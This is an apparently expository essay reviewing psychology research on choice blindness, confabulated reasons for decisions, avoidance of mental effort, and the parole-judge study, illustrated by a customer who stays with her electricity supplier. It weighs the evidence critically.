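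The researchers then compared explanations of swapped choices with explanations of real ones and found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain they were. Participants did not hesitate more or say less when discussing the faces they had rejected.

Researchers have since found choice blindness for voices, gambles, the taste of jam, the smell of tea, and answers to personality questionnaires. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, counts at least 60 studies that replicated the effect. The most surprising of these studies are about moral and political opinions, which we might expect people to know better than their taste in strangers' faces.

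In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Strandberg gave 160 people a paper survey of their moral opinions. As participants turned the pages, a hidden patch of paper came away and left the opposite statement above their original answer. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that they should be allowed to. The researchers reversed two statements for each person, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Many then argued coherently for the view they had just rejected.

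During a Swedish election campaign, Hall's group used a similar trick to alter voters' answers in favour of the opposing coalition. Participants noticed at most 22% of the altered answers. When the researchers then asked how they intended to vote, up to 48% were willing to consider the other side, while ordinary polls had found at most 10% of voters open to switching. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions when they tried a version of this in Argentina. Their participants were also less confident about the altered answers than about their real ones, even when they let the alterations stand. So there is much better evidence that people will defend an opinion they don't hold than that a few altered answers can change their vote.

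### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

All these figures depend on people speaking up when they notice the swap. If someone notices it and says nothing, the experimenter will count her as blind to it. If she then praises the wrong face to be polite, she is not confabulating, because she knows she didn't choose it.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested how often people fail to notice that their choices have been swapped. They ran the experiment on a computer, once with 41 people choosing between colour photographs and once with 23 people choosing between women's faces. They swapped eight of the 30 choices. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

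With the colour photographs, participants had let 138 swaps pass without comment, but they later picked out 115 of them. The ten people who had never objected identified nearly seven of the eight swaps each, on average. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing these pictures. Another common explanation, among people who had objected to only some swaps, was that they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

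This is strong evidence that some people who seem choice-blind notice the swap but don't mention it. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed 65.5% of the swaps they did not report. But most of the swaps behind this estimate come from the experiment with colour photographs. With faces, the material Johansson's group used, participants later picked out only 20 of the 68 swaps they had not mentioned. They may have noticed more than 20, because they failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had mentioned. If they were equally likely to remember a swap they had noticed whether or not they mentioned it, and if we allow for some lucky guesses, they missed roughly half of the 68.

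Asking people afterwards can also overstate how many noticed the swaps at the time. A participant who learns that there were swaps can look at the sheet, remember which picture she preferred and which one she had to explain, and work out that they were different, even if she didn't make that comparison earlier. Grassi and colleagues accept that later recognition is only indirect evidence of noticing. Once they knew about the swaps, all the participants who answered the question said they had noticed, but with faces only about half had mentioned it beforehand.

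Grassi and colleagues therefore also measured pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary choices, including swaps they didn't mention. With faces, this was true even of swaps that they neither mentioned nor recognised later. Grassi and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were surprised and knew it. But pupils also widen with mental effort, and a person might react to something odd without realising what it is. Accounts of an earlier eye-tracking study by Pärnamets and colleagues (2023) also differ. Vogel reports that it found very little difference between unnoticed swaps and ordinary choices, while Grassi and colleagues report that it found pupils widened after unnoticed swaps.

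Participants may notice a swap but not report it, and a simpler way to deal with this is to tell them to look for swaps. Vogel and his colleagues tested this online with 200 people. Half received no warning and missed 58% of the swaps. The others were told that swaps would occur and that they should catch them, and they could reject a face by pressing a button. They still missed 24%. Politeness can't explain these misses, although some participants may not have been paying much attention.

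Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people can also reject the option they wanted. They asked 80 people to choose between faces by moving a cursor to the one they preferred. When the researchers swapped the faces but left the cursor alone, participants accepted the wrong face 77% of the time. On other trials, the researchers made the cursor veer to the wrong side and then showed the face the participant had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, with high confidence, by pressing a button that said they preferred the other one.

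People are unlikely to have rejected the right face out of politeness. They probably inferred that the face was wrong because the cursor had gone to the wrong place. So what people see happening around them can mislead them about what they chose, as well as why they chose it.

People notice more swaps when the options are dissimilar, when they feel strongly about the options and when they are confident. Grassi and colleagues cite one experiment in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and another in which people noticed almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in exams. The 13% figure from the original experiment therefore can't be used to predict how often someone would accept the wrong job or flat.

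### What people can still recall about a choice

Evidence suggests that forgetting doesn't fully explain choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (2014) describes an experiment in which people rated how sympathetic they found someone, and later saw an altered rating presented as their own. The vast majority could still roughly reproduce their original rating, and those who hadn't reported the change were as accurate as those who had. The people who hadn't reported it remembered enough to catch the change, but either didn't use that memory or noticed the change and didn't say so.

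People can also learn to make better use of what they remember. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues compared this with the roughly 20% detected in Johansson's experiment, but their own participants detected clearly more than that even without help. The researchers concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of attention.

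The result shows that people know more about a choice than they reveal when simply asked why they made it. But to notice a swap, a person only needs to remember which face she chose. An interview that makes her dwell on the face would help her remember it, even if everything she said about her reasons was wrong. To show that the interview improved her knowledge of her reasons, researchers would need to know her actual reasons and compare them with her answers.

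Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables*, tried to find out when people are most easily misled about a choice. They showed 30 people a moving face and a rotating spiral, superimposed, and let them choose which to concentrate on. A computer estimated which image each person was attending to from brain activity recorded by electrodes on the scalp. The screen then showed this estimate or, on a quarter of the trials, the opposite. Participants knew this could happen, and had to report which image they had really chosen and how sure they were.

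Their reports matched the computer's reading 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. False feedback also reversed the usual relation between confidence and accuracy, with confident reports right 46% of the time and unconfident ones 66%. People tended to make confident mistakes when the brain signal favouring one image over the other had been weak and unsteady. Rebouillat and colleagues think that people combine what they can tell about their own choice with any outside evidence, and rely more on the outside evidence when their own is poor.

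The computer was wrong about a fifth of the time when the researchers tested it on trials where they knew the answer. If it misclassified someone who was attending to the face, the "false" feedback would be true, and the researchers would wrongly count a person who confidently agreed with it as confabulating. Such errors might well be more common when the signal is weak, which could produce the same pattern. Rebouillat and colleagues checked this on practice trials and found that the signal was no weaker when the computer was wrong. This reduces the concern, but the conclusion still depends on an imperfect measure of people's attention.

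The participants also never said *why* they chose the face or the spiral. At most, the experiment shows how people come to be confidently wrong about what they chose. If explanations work in the same way, the least reliable ones would concern choices that left little trace, and a person's confidence would not be a guide to which ones those are. The customer's choice was probably one of these, so she has little evidence of her own to weigh against the obvious outside fact that she is still with the supplier.

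### What a swap cannot show about real choices

If a person is sincere and hasn't noticed the swap, the researchers know that her explanation is not the reason for her choice. They know this only because they misled her about what she chose. The experiment therefore proves that people can invent explanations without realising it, but not that they do so for choices they really made.

Johansson and his colleagues argue that the result may extend to choices that weren't swapped. If explanations of real and swapped choices are equally detailed and equally certain, and no analysis of the language can tell them apart, then people may be producing them in the same way. This is a fair reason for suspicion, but it is weak evidence. People have only so many things to say about a face, so they will mention the eyes, the hair and the smile whether they are remembering their reasons or inventing them.

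Vogel and his colleagues scanned the brains of 57 people as they silently explained real and swapped choices. When participants explained a swapped choice without noticing the swap, there was more activity in regions that people use for thinking about other people's minds, and in others associated with memory and control. Explaining real choices involved no additional region. Vogel argues that if people had a special faculty for looking up their own reasons, it should have shown up when they explained real choices.

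Vogel admits that this interpretation is tentative. A scan might miss such a faculty, or people might use it on every trial, find nothing useful when the choice was swapped, and then start to invent reasons. The extra activity could also come from a conflict between what they remembered and what they were looking at. He suggests studying confabulation that isn't provoked by false information, but points out that researchers would then need another way to show that an explanation is wrong.

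The experiments also differ from ordinary life because participants have to explain a swapped choice, which their own preferences did not produce. People explaining a real choice can often get near the truth by thinking about what they generally like. If someone usually prefers faces with dark eyes and says she chose a face for "her eyes", she may well be right, even if she was guessing.

### Three accounts of where invented reasons come from

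If people do sometimes invent reasons for real choices, how they invent them determines which causes they are likely to leave out.

The psychologist Max Coltheart thinks that confabulation comes from a general drive to find causes. People find unexplained events unsettling and explanations satisfying, so they accept the first plausible explanation. On this view, P.S. explained what his left hand did much as he might have explained any other event whose cause he didn't know.

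The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks that people use the same mental faculty, which psychologists call *mind-reading*, to understand themselves and others. In his view, people can directly observe their sensations, mental images and inner speech, but have to interpret these, along with their own behaviour, to find out what they believe, want or have decided. Vogel reviews considerable evidence for views of this kind. Children begin to attribute beliefs and desires to themselves at about the same age as they do to others, though this is somewhat disputed. People who nod because an experimenter has asked them to, for an unrelated reason, become more confident in their own opinion of an argument.

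On this view, people can still be good at explaining themselves. Someone who interprets her own behaviour has far more evidence than an onlooker, including everything she said to herself while choosing. She will go wrong where that evidence is thin or misleading, as it is after a swap.

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2019), in *Confabulating Reasons*, argues against both Coltheart and Carruthers that people who confabulate are mostly trying to justify themselves. On her account, reasoning evolved partly to show others that one is reliable, and people who are asked why they chose something respond with an argument for the choice. Their explanation describes their psychology only as a by-product.

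She points to the shoppers who denied that position had influenced them. People do sometimes attribute their behaviour to causes that are not reasons, and position could be such a cause. But it is no reason to prefer one pair of stockings, and the shoppers were confident that they had chosen rationally. She makes a similar point about the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's story of a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and remain close. Most people say that this was wrong, and some explain that the couple might have a deformed child or damage their relationship, although the story rules out both. People keep their verdict even when their reasons fail, which suggests that they gave those reasons to defend it.

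Haidt's participants may not have been confabulating, however. Bortolotti notes that they might have been answering the question "What is wrong with it?", in which case they gave poor justifications rather than explanations. The job-applicant experiment by Nisbett and Bellows also fits poorly with Bergamaschi Ganapini's account. The observers made much the same mistakes about liking as the people who had read the file, although they had made no judgement to defend. A shared theory about why people like each other explains this better than a wish to look rational.

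These accounts predict different explanations from someone who chose badly because she was tired. A person searching for causes would name tiredness if she remembered it and it seemed a plausible cause. A person reading her own mind would name it if she would say the same of someone else in her position. A person justifying herself would tend to leave it out, because "I was tired" is no argument for the option she chose, though she might offer it later as an excuse if the choice turned out badly. Experiments with swapped photographs can't show which account is right, because all three predict that people will praise the face in front of them.

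More than one of them may be correct, depending on the question. A friend is more likely to hear about the table after asking "What happened when you looked at the other companies?", which invites a description, than after asking "Why on earth are you still with them?", which invites a defence.

### Whether an invented reason can become a preference

People can be wrong about why they made a choice and still reveal something true about themselves. The man who mentioned earrings may really like them, even though they weren't why he chose that face. His confabulation might help a researcher predict his next choice, but she would have to test it on choices that nobody had interfered with.

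Invented reasons may also create preferences. Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *False beliefs and confabulation can lead to lasting changes in political attitudes*, altered participants' answers to political questions so that the answers expressed the opposite view. Some participants were asked only to check the altered answers, and others were also asked to give arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions a week later, their opinions had moved towards the altered answers, and considerably further among those who had given arguments. The first experiment had 140 participants, and a second with 232 produced the same results.

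People who gave arguments moved further than those who only checked their answers, so giving reasons seems to have made a difference of its own. People who accept an altered answer may never have had much of an opinion, but that doesn't explain the difference between the two groups. The effect of giving reasons need not depend on the reasons being confabulated. Someone who produces three decent arguments for a higher petrol tax may find them convincing however she came up with them.

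The evidence for faces is more mixed. In Vogel's online study, people who had missed a swap were more likely to choose the substituted face when they saw the pair again. But in the experiment with the cursor, an ordinary swap had no statistically significant effect on later choices. Grassi and colleagues suspect many such changes are conscious. A person who hardly cares which face she picked may see the other one, decide it is just as good, and stick with it.

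Fiery Cushman (2020) argues in *Rationalization Is Rational* that making up reasons afterwards can be a sensible way to learn. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which do not work by weighing reasons but often contain useful information. By working out what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them, people turn some of this information into a form they can reason with. Suppose a man avoids a certain street at night out of habit. He tells himself that it must be dangerous, though this was never his reason. If he formed the habit because of unpleasant experiences he has forgotten, his new belief may be true, and he can warn a visitor.

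This defence works only if whatever produced the behaviour was responding to something worth knowing. A swapped photograph fails this test because the experimenter chose it, and the participant's habits played no part. The customer's case is less clear. If she stayed out of a habit formed by years of correct bills, then "I trust them" turns that habit into a useful belief about the supplier. If she stayed because the table was long, her staying contains no information about the supplier, and her explanation would lead her to adopt a preference for reliability because of a website's layout.

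Bortolotti defends confabulation on other grounds. She concedes that people who invent an explanation often adopt further unfounded beliefs along with it, such as that one of four identical pairs of stockings is brighter than the rest. But she thinks giving an explanation helps people see themselves as competent and coherent, which makes them more persistent in pursuing their goals and better at acquiring and using information. Someone who always had to answer "I don't know" when asked about her choices might lose confidence in her ability to make them.

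That may benefit the customer, but it doesn't make her explanation more accurate, and it could make the mistake harder to correct. If she comes to think of herself as someone who puts reliability first, she may turn down a cheaper company next year for that reason, even if her friend has done all the comparing. Her explanation would then correctly predict her choice, even though her preference for reliability began with her not wanting to read a table.

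## How limits on mental effort shape choices

The customer's explanation misleads her friend only if the work of comparing tariffs affected what she did. The experiments so far show that people can overlook a cause, but none was about mental work.

Psychologists have long assumed that people avoid mental work when they can. In 1943 Clark Hull proposed a "law of less work": if two actions bring the same reward but one takes more work, an animal will gradually learn to choose the easier one. Many experiments on physical effort supported him. Other writers applied the idea to thinking, and called people "lazy organisms" and "cognitive misers". But Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, noted that researchers had mostly used the idea to explain their results and seemed never to have tested it directly.

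### Effort as a price

One simple way to describe how effort enters a choice is to say that a person chooses the option with the highest

V − λC

where V is the option's value to her apart from the effort, C is the mental work it takes, and λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the price of effort, meaning how much value she would give up to avoid one unit of work. The product λC is the *effort cost*.

Suppose our customer can stay with her supplier or compare the tariffs and switch. Staying is worth £30 to her, because she likes getting correct bills, and takes no work. Switching is worth £120, the saving she expects over the year, but takes two hours of reading and arithmetic. On a good evening she would pay £10 to avoid an hour of that work, so switching is worth £120 − 2 × £10 = £100 after subtracting the effort. This is more than £30, so she switches. On a bad evening she would pay £60 to avoid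 an hour of it, which reduces the value of switching to £120 − 2 × £60 = £0, and she stays.

V is the same on both evenings because she wants the same things from an electricity supplier, but her choice reverses when λ passes £45. If her friend did the comparing for her, C would fall to zero and she would switch suppliers on either evening.

In this example, "I trust them" reflects a real preference, since she values correct bills at £30. But she values them at £30 on the good evening too, so her trust can't explain why she stays on one evening and switches on the other.

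C and λ can vary separately. A customer who is slow at arithmetic has more work to do, so her C is higher. One who finds the same work more unpleasant has a higher λ, and tiredness over a working day might raise it. Some limits instead cap how much work a customer can do. If a customer has only 20 minutes before bed, she can't do two hours of comparing that evening, however willing she is.

### Heuristics and bounded rationality

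The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that theories of choice should take such limits into account. People don't have the information or the computing power to find the best option, so they often stop looking when they find one that is good enough. He called this *bounded rationality*. On this view, the customer who closes the table may be behaving sensibly, because although she gets a worse tariff than she could have had, she saves two hours of work.

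Effort can affect how she decides as well as what she chooses. She could use a heuristic, a shortcut that ignores or simplifies some of the information, such as picking the tariff with the lowest unit rate. Some researchers have proposed measuring mental work by counting simple steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers. If each of 12 tariffs has a unit rate, a standing charge and an exit fee, a full comparison means reading 36 numbers and working out 12 annual bills. Finding the lowest unit rate means reading only 12 numbers and remembering the smallest so far.

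The shortcut is less accurate, because the tariff with the lowest unit rate may have a high standing charge. Suppose the shortcut saves her £90 on average instead of £120, and takes half an hour instead of two hours. The table gives V − λC for each way of deciding.

| Price of an hour's effort | Compare everything | Lowest unit rate | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10 | £100 | £85 | £30 |
| £60 | £0 | £60 | £30 |
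| £150 | −£180 | £15 | £30 |

A customer choosing an energy tariff might compare every term when that is easy, use the shortcut of comparing only unit rates when it takes more effort, and not look at all when it takes more still. Someone who watched her use the shortcut might think she cares about unit rates and not exit fees, when in fact she cares about both but reading the exit fees wasn't worth the effort. Whether people can say which shortcut they used is a separate question.

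Kool and colleagues point out that people may also use heuristics for other reasons, such as to save time or to make a complicated problem manageable. The rule V − λC describes what people tend to choose rather than a calculation they make, since working it out for every way of deciding would often take more effort than comparing the tariffs.

People might come to avoid mental effort through a simple kind of learning. If hard thinking is slightly unpleasant, and makes a person slightly less likely to repeat the choice that led to it, she will drift towards easier options, even if she has never thought about effort.

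### Three senses of "hidden"

When someone gives a reason that leaves effort out, the effort may have been hidden in any of three senses.

- She doesn't feel it. The customer closes the page and picks up her phone without any sense that the table was hard going.
- She feels it but doesn't connect it with her choice. She remembers that the table made her weary, but believes she stayed because the supplier is reliable.
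- She knows about it and doesn't say so, because she doesn't want to look lazy.

A customer who chooses not to mention the table may still know why she made her choice. Her explanation shows a lack of self-knowledge only if she didn't notice the mental effort or didn't connect it with her choice.

How to get a better answer depends on why the customer didn't mention the effort. If she is embarrassed, a promise of confidentiality might be enough. If she felt weary but believes the weariness made no difference, that promise won't help, but her friend could still ask whether the table was tiring and draw his own conclusion. If she felt nothing, no question about that evening would reveal the effort, and he would have to find out whether she chooses differently when the table is shorter.

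### The two decks of cards

Kool and colleagues tested whether the law of less work applies to thinking. In their *demand selection task*, people repeatedly choose between an easier and a harder mental task.

In their first experiment, 43 people aged 18 to 26 saw two decks of cards on a screen, one orange and one green. On each of 500 trials, they took a numbered card from either deck. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. Both judgements are easy, but changing from one to the other takes some mental work. On the easier deck, people took about a third of a second longer to answer when the task had just changed.

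The only important difference between the decks was that the colour changed from the previous trial 10% of the time in one and 90% of the time in the other. Kool and colleagues didn't mention this to participants. They told them to move between the decks as they liked, and to choose one more often if it began to seem preferable.

On average, participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. They couldn't have been trying to finish early, because they believed the session would last an hour however fast they worked. Avoiding mistakes doesn't explain the preference either, because the 14 participants who made mistakes at a higher rate on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time.

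Some participants might have preferred one task, such as judging whether a number was odd or even, and chosen the easier deck to keep doing it. So Kool and colleagues ran a follow-up with eight people in which this strategy wouldn't work. They chose the easier deck 78% of the time.

In a questionnaire afterwards, twelve participants said there had been no difference between the decks. They still said they hadn't noticed one when a later question told them that, for some participants, one deck changed colour more often. These twelve had chosen the easier deck 71% of the time. The overall average implies that the other 31 chose it about 67% of the time, so noticing the difference doesn't seem to have made people more likely to avoid the work.

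This is the experiment's best evidence that effort can influence a choice without the person noticing, but it is weak. Eight of the twelve chose the easier deck more often than the harder one. If each person had been equally likely to favour either deck, eight or more would have favoured the easier one about one time in five. The result is statistically significant only because Kool and colleagues also took into account how strongly each person preferred a deck.

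The questionnaire may also have missed some participants' impressions of the decks, because they answered it only after 500 trials. Someone with a faint sense that the green deck was smoother might have thought it too vague to mention and ticked "no".

### Evidence that effort acts as a cost

Five further experiments make it more likely that people were avoiding mental work itself. In one, 16 people chose between two sources of subtraction problems and picked the source that never required them to carry a digit 73% of the time. In another, 19 people first did a block of trials without a choice of deck. Those who slowed down most when the task changed later avoided the harder option most. We would expect this if switching tasks took more work for them, making C higher.

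People who choose the easier deck also get through each card faster, so they might be choosing it for its speed rather than its ease. To separate effort from speed, Kool and colleagues invented a game played on a grid of 88 squares, some of them filled with coloured pieces. Players could win by either filling or clearing the whole grid, four pieces at a time. One key added pieces when they were blue and removed them when they were green, and the other key did the opposite. Players who switched from filling to clearing therefore had to reverse the rules they were using.

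In about three quarters of the games, the number of pieces suddenly changed. A player who had been filling the grid might now find it nearly empty, and clearing it would be much quicker. When the change made their current plan the slower one, players kept to it 43% of the time. At the start of a game, when they had no plan to give up, they chose the slower plan only 34% of the time. They were apparently willing to take longer to win to avoid changing the rules in their heads.

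Another group of players received one cent or ten cents for each game they finished. They stuck with the slower plan 32% of the time and began with it 30% of the time, which is not a reliable difference. If players had stuck with the slower plan only because their fingers were used to it, money should not have mattered. In terms of the rule, the payment raised V for finishing sooner above λC.

The effects are sometimes smaller than with the two decks. In *Switching Between Cognitive Control States?* (Ileri-Tayar, Bugg and Kool, 2026), people named animals in drawings that had animal names printed over them. They had to concentrate harder to ignore a name that didn't match the drawing. The cards changed between matching and mismatching twice in each batch of 12 from one deck and nine times in each batch from the other. Half the cards in each deck matched, and people worked through both at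 about the same speed. The 64 participants chose the deck with fewer changes 57.8% of the time. In a second, preregistered experiment, 86 people chose a deck with mostly matching cards over one with mostly mismatching cards 56.6% of the time, although they were slightly slower on the mostly matching deck.

If people with no preference would have chosen each deck half the time, these figures mean that effort changed only roughly eight choices in every hundred in the first of these experiments, and eighteen in every hundred in the one with coloured numbers. So, as with the memorised word pairs, people who gave another reason, such as that the deck was on the left, may often have been right.

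### Whether people must notice the effort

*Avoiding the Conflict* (Desender et al., 2017) argues that people avoid mental work only when they are aware of it. Participants chose between two versions of a task. One version more often created a conflict between possible responses, using images flashed too briefly for participants to see. Participants could therefore find one version harder without being able to see why.

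Across three experiments, people who noticed that one version of the task was harder came to prefer the easier one. Those who noticed no difference developed no such preference and chose by features unrelated to difficulty, such as an option's colour or its place on the screen. Both groups performed the task equally well, so the people who noticed the difference had not simply found the hard version harder than the others did.

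If this is true in general, people can avoid a task without knowing what makes it hard, but they must first feel that it is hard. Effort would then rarely influence a choice without being felt.

Dunn, Gaspar and Risko, in *Cue Awareness in Avoiding Effortful Control* (2019), tried to test the same idea by making some people more likely to notice the difference. They publicly registered their predictions and methods before collecting data. They gave 199 students a version of the two decks in which the task changed 30% of the time in one deck and 70% in the other. The students did 50 trials with each deck, then 50 in which they could choose between the decks. About half knew in advance that they could win $2 by correctly answering a question about the task.

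Students who knew about a possible $2 bonus chose the easier deck 63% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, but the data were inconclusive about whether this difference was real or due to chance. There was also no good evidence that knowing about the bonus made students notice more. When Dunn and colleagues asked which deck had changed colour more often, 71% of those who knew about the bonus answered correctly, compared with 62% of those who didn't.

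Dunn and colleagues then ran an analysis they hadn't preregistered. After answering, each student could stand by the answer or gamble on a card that seemed to have an even chance of winning the $2. They treated standing by a correct answer as a sign of awareness. The 91 students who did this avoided the harder deck, while the rest chose each deck about equally often.

Some of those 91 were probably just lucky. Thirty-nine students stood by a wrong answer, and if students who didn't know were equally likely to guess either way, about as many would have stood by a right answer by luck. Dunn and colleagues also acknowledge that they asked about the decks after the students had chosen between them, so a student could have worked out her answer from her own choices. If she had mostly avoided the left deck, she might conclude that it was the one that kept changing. But if all the students had answered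 this way, those who were confidently wrong should have preferred the harder deck, and on average they chose it only about half the time.

A more basic difficulty is that Dunn and colleagues, unlike Kool and colleagues, told students to choose the deck they believed to be less effortful. Students who couldn't tell which deck that was couldn't follow the instruction. So the experiment is a good test of whether people can identify the easier deck, but a poor test of whether effort affects the choices of people who aren't looking for it.

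Desender and colleagues let people choose freely, so their results are the stronger challenge to the idea that people avoid effort they don't notice. The results don't prove that people avoided the difficulty because they noticed it, or rule out that a larger difference in difficulty could influence people who don't notice it. The decks in the 2010 experiment differed greatly in difficulty, which may be why twelve people could avoid work they didn't notice. But most people notice a large difference, which leaves researchers with few people to study.

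### Detecting effort and disliking it

A person who chooses both decks equally often may not mind the harder work, or may mind it but not know which deck is harder. *Measuring Demand Avoidance with the Demand Selection Task* argues that the task doesn't separate detecting demand from avoiding it, which makes it an unreliable way to compare groups. In the first of its three studies, most participants didn't reliably avoid the harder task. Those who did had better working memory, meaning they could hold more in mind at once.

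People with better working memory avoided the harder deck more, even though people with poor working memory should find it more of a strain. This makes sense if good memory helps people learn which deck is which. Learning may also explain why people who notice the difference avoid the harder deck more. They may dislike effort no more than anyone else, but know which deck requires less of it.

This objection matters less for everyday choices. Experimenters deliberately hide the difference between the decks, but the customer could see that a table with dozens of tariffs would be hard work as soon as it loaded. She didn't need 500 trials to find out which option was easier, so she probably did feel the effort. If her explanation leaves it out, she more likely failed to connect it with her choice than failed to notice it.

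A different objection is that people often seek out mental work. They do crosswords and Sudoku for fun, and they don't reliably choose doing nothing over an effortful task. Kool and colleagues compare the person doing a crossword to a weightlifter. They say the effort counts against both activities, but each person gets something from it that outweighs it, such as a sense of mastery. Doing nothing takes no effort, but it can be boring, so its V may be low.

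Kool and colleagues argue that their theory of mental effort can be tested, even though some unseen benefit could always outweigh the effort. It predicts that people will choose the easier of two tasks when the other benefits are the same. This is a fair argument, but it makes the claim more modest. People given only two tasks tend to choose the easier one, but it doesn't follow that they would rather not think at all. If the customer ignored the tariff table and then spent an hour on a crossword, we would learn that comparing tariffs gave her no pleasure to offset the work, not that she was too tired to think.

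### Avoiding difficult decisions

*Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk* (da Silva Castanheira and Otto, 2026) examines whether people avoid decisions that are hard to make. Such decisions are closer to choosing an electricity supplier than sorting coloured numbers is.

The experiments used pairs of gambles. A typical hard pair offered an 84% chance of $355, and $250 otherwise, against a 35% chance of $611, and $192 otherwise. The average winnings from these two gambles are nearly equal, at $338.20 and $338.65. A typical easy pair had averages of $300.95 and $243.05. In the first experiment, 33 people rated how mentally demanding each decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The hard pairs scored 3.88 on average and the easy ones 2.09. People also took longer over the hard pairs and were less confident about them.

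In the second experiment, one abstract picture led to pairs of gambles that were hard to choose between, and another led to easy pairs. About 80 people learned which picture led to which kind, then chose between the pictures 100 times. The researchers told them to pick the set of gambles they preferred and did not mention difficulty. The typical participant chose the picture that led to hard decisions 27% of the time.

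People might have avoided the hard pairs because they were bad at them, rather than because the pairs took more effort. To check this, da Silva Castanheira and Otto looked at the 22 participants who chose the better gamble in more than half of the hard pairs. These participants also preferred the easy decisions, though less strongly, and chose the hard ones 36% of the time.

The researchers matched the two kinds of pair on the average value of their gambles, but the better gamble in an easy pair is well above that average. Someone who always picks the better gamble will therefore win more from the easy pairs. People picked it in 95% of the easy pairs in the first experiment, so some may have preferred these pairs because they were more profitable. Thinking about a near-tie is also rather pointless, since it makes little difference which gamble one picks.

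A third experiment used the widening of pupils as a measure of mental effort. To the researchers' surprise, pupils widened more when people were choosing between the gambles in easy pairs. The size of this response predicted who would later avoid the hard decisions, but a measure of effort that is higher for the easier task is difficult to interpret. The best evidence that the hard decisions took more effort is still that people said so.

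The experiments make it more plausible that people sometimes avoid a difficult comparison by keeping what they have. They don't show how people would explain this choice if asked.

### Unnoticed effort and invented reasons in the same choice

The fourth premise of the argument is that people can attribute a choice to a preference when a limit on mental effort caused it. To observe this directly, researchers would have to find people who avoid effort without realising it and then give another reason for the same choice. None of these experiments shows people doing both.

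Kool and colleagues came closest when they asked all their participants, including the twelve who noticed no difference, "How did you choose between decks?" But they don't report the answers. Some of the twelve may have said they liked orange better than green, which could have been an invented reason. Others may have said they chose at random, which would have been wrong, but would not have mistaken the effect of effort for a preference. If any said that one deck felt smoother, they were more aware of the difference than they seemed.

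The swapped-photograph experiment has the opposite gap. People gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, but the experimenters hadn't made one face harder to choose than the other. Together, the two findings make it reasonable to guess, but do not show, that people avoid effort without realizing it and invent a reason afterwards.

The results from Desender and colleagues give some reason to doubt the third premise, that resource limits are among the causes people can't discover by introspection. Participants who noticed no difference in difficulty chose by colour or position and didn't avoid the hard version, so one who said "I liked the colour" might well have been right. Those who did avoid the hard version knew that it was harder, and could presumably have said so. If most choices are like this, the premise is true only in the weaker sense that people feel the effort but don't always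 recognise that it influenced their choice.

The deck experiments can't show how often that happens. Their results cover whether people noticed that one deck was harder, but not whether they thought this had affected their choices.

Researchers could directly test whether the number of tariffs on offer affects switching by showing some customers a table of three and others a table of forty. Each customer's own tariff and the cheapest alternative would be the same in both. If more people stayed with their supplier when the table was long, its length must have kept some of them there. The researchers could then ask everyone why they chose as they did and, separately, whether the table was tiring and whether its length made a difference.

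Suppose more people stayed with their supplier after seeing the long table, but they said they stayed because they trusted the supplier and denied that the table's length had mattered. Some of them would have been wrong about a cause of their choice and given a preference as the reason instead. If they also said the table was tiring, they would have felt the effort but not connected it with their choice. The researchers still couldn't tell which customers were mistaken, because some would have stayed anyway.

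## Fatigue and hunger as unstated causes of decisions

A customer who compares tariffs on one evening and gives up on another may be more tired on the second. If she then says she stayed with her supplier because she trusts it, her explanation leaves out the tiredness that affected her choice. The best-known evidence that bodily states affect experienced people making serious decisions comes from Israeli parole judges, who seemed to become harsher the longer they went without a break. But to show that fatigue is an unstated cause, researchers also need to know how the judges explained their rulings.

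### Parole rulings between meals

*Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days. The judges sat on two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests. Most rulings were about parole, and the rest about matters such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. A morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

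At the start of each session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. This share fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. All eight judges were more favourable at the start of a session than at the end.

Almost half of the rulings that Danziger and colleagues counted as rejections only postponed the decision, usually by about a month, so the fall to nearly zero doesn't mean that the judges turned everyone down for good. They included postponements because these also leave the prisoner where he is. They suggest that making one decision after another tires judges, who then choose the easier option of changing nothing. On average, favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes and had written verdicts of 90 words, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavourable ones. This fits their suggestion, but even a rested judge may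 decide a hopeless case quickly.

Danziger and colleagues did not measure hunger, mood or fatigue. The judges ate in every break, so the data can't separate the effect of food from the effect of rest. When the researchers analysed the number of cases and the minutes since the break together, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. Hunger should depend more on the minutes, so this result gives some reason to doubt that hunger explains the finding, which is popularly called the "hungry judge effect". It doesn't settle the matter, because the two measures rise together too closely.

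### What the board members believed

Danziger and colleagues also asked 16 parole board members, including judges, criminologists and social workers, which of three possible patterns fitted the judges' rulings. Fifteen said that the order of cases made no difference, one said that prisoners' chances improved as a session went on, and none chose the pattern found in the data.

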